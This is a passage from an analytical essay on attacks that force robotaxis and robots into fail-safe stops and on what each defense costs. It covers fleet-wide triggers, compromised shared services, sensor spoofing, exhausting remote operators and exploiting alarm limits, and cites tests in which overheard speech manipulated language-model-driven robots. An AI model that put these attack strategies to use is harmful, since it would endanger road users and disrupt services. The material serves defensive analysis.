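If an attacker triggers r stops an hour and each lasts T hours, an average of r·T machines are stopped at any time. In the cone example above, that is about one car. To disable a fleet, the attacker needs to either trigger many machines at once or make each stop last much longer.

A shared radio signal can provide such a trigger, as it did at the drone shows. One source of interference affects every receiver within range, although more than half the drones in Hong Kong stayed in the air.

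Shared software makes an attack easier to repeat. *D4+* (2025) warns that a driver who finds a maneuver that makes one automated car crash could use it against others worldwide. The same applies to maneuvers that make a car stop. But someone still has to perform the maneuver near each car, so shared software alone does not let an attacker stop a whole fleet at once.

An attacker could trigger the fallback in many systems at once by compromising an online service they share. Steinberg and Gal consider a compromised speech recognition service the most likely way to reach many robots simultaneously, but they did not test it. A false road closure in a map that all of a company's cars download could have a similar effect. Both attacks are plausible, but neither has been demonstrated yet.

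Remote operators are another shared resource. In the earlier queue example, 20 operators had a combined 220 minutes or so of spare time in each hour of an ordinary day. If each blocked car took an operator ten minutes, nine groups, each blocking cars as fast as the four activists in San Francisco, would use up that spare time. Cars with unrelated problems would then have to wait too.

Public evidence that an attacker could stop a robotaxi fleet is indirect and comes from unintended group stops. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2023 incident in which about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked narrow streets. The December 2025 blackout had a larger effect. On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars again stood in San Francisco's traffic lanes after the fireworks. Some had run out of charge, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis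 stalled and caught fire on July 4*. An attacker might not be able to create such conditions but could wait for them and add to the load.

### What each defense gives up

If a false alarm produces the same data as a real one, no rule can make the machine continue in the first case and stop in the second, as the earlier result on situations that look alike implies. Designers must therefore give the machine more information, make each stop less harmful, or accept that it will sometimes ignore a real hazard.

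If lidar detects an obstacle but the camera shows an empty road, the car has a reason to doubt the lidar. However, an attacker can try to deceive both sensors. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), coordinated false camera and lidar data caused a phantom object to be detected in 342 of 400 attempts. The researchers added the objects to existing data and used a detector that normally works with lidar alone, so the result does not show how often the attack would fool a real car.

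The larger drawback of requiring both sensors to agree, as with other redundant channels, is more missed obstacles. At the miss rates Cao and colleagues measured within 10 meters, the share of missed objects would rise from 5.2% to 29.1%. An attacker who wants a crash would then need to hide the obstacle from only one sensor. When the sensors disagree, the vehicle should slow down and look again rather than continue at full speed.

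Graded reactions make a false alarm less disruptive. Ganiuly and colleagues had the car brake hard only after an obstacle appeared in three consecutive frames, which cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. At ten frames a second, this delays hard braking for a real obstacle by 0.2 seconds, or 5.6 meters at 100 km/h. The rule also fails if the attacker can keep a false obstacle in view for three frames.

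They also tested the opposite error, in which a real vehicle ahead briefly disappeared from the car's perception. This caused collisions in 27.3% of motorway runs. Slowing down whenever perception became unstable reduced the figure to 9.4% and lengthened trips by 6.8%. With all the safeguards on, collisions across all scenarios fell by 68.9% and false emergency braking by 54.1%, so some protection against both kinds of attacker is possible. An attacker can still make the car drive slowly, but gains much less from that than from blocking a road.

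Wan and colleagues suggest safety margins that shrink at lower speeds. At 10 km/h, a car that takes one second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² stops within 4 meters, so it could creep past a box at the roadside instead of waiting forever. It would have less room to stop if a child stepped out from behind the box. If a person stands in front of the car, it must stay stopped, whatever that person intends.

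Resuming quickly shortens T. The system must verify that a restart command comes from an authorized operator, since otherwise an attacker could send a stopped car into danger. It seems sensible to let anybody stop a machine but only authorized people restart it. If stopping also required authorization, a robot might ignore a stranger who shouts that a child is in the way. Steinberg and Gal tried a rule of this kind, along with cross-checks against the camera, repeat thresholds and a cautious mode without hard stops, all by changing only the models' written instructions. Every defense that reduced the attacks also weakened the response to real hazards. Sending the operator's commands through a separate trusted channel is more promising, because the robot can then distinguish them from overheard speech.

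Restarting quickly also leaves less time to check for people near or under the car, which is how the Cruise accident became worse. A car that tries too readily to get past an obstruction may misjudge why the road is blocked, as a Waymo did when it tried to pass police vehicles on Highway 280. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes the car edging toward a gap until officers closed it. Nothing indicates that a measure against deliberate blocking caused this, but such a measure could produce the same behavior.

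Limiting repeated triggers is the riskiest defense if the system does it by ignoring alarms. An attacker could raise three false alarms so that the car ignores a fourth, real one. If the system ends the mission after the third activation, the attacker can end it with three false alarms. A company can instead count unexplained stops across its fleet and route other cars around the street where they occur. The cars then still react to every alarm, but the attacker has in effect closed that street to them.

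Keeping extra remote operators on duty raises expenses more than it reduces safety, provided they stay alert through long quiet periods and do not rush decisions when requests pile up. However, remote operators cannot always free a stuck car. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that got stuck among traffic cones that were not blocking the road. It called for remote help twice, which made the problem worse, and the trip was delayed by more than ten minutes before a roadside team arrived. A remote operator also cannot lift a cone off a hood, so a company that expects deliberate blocking needs people close enough to reach its cars.
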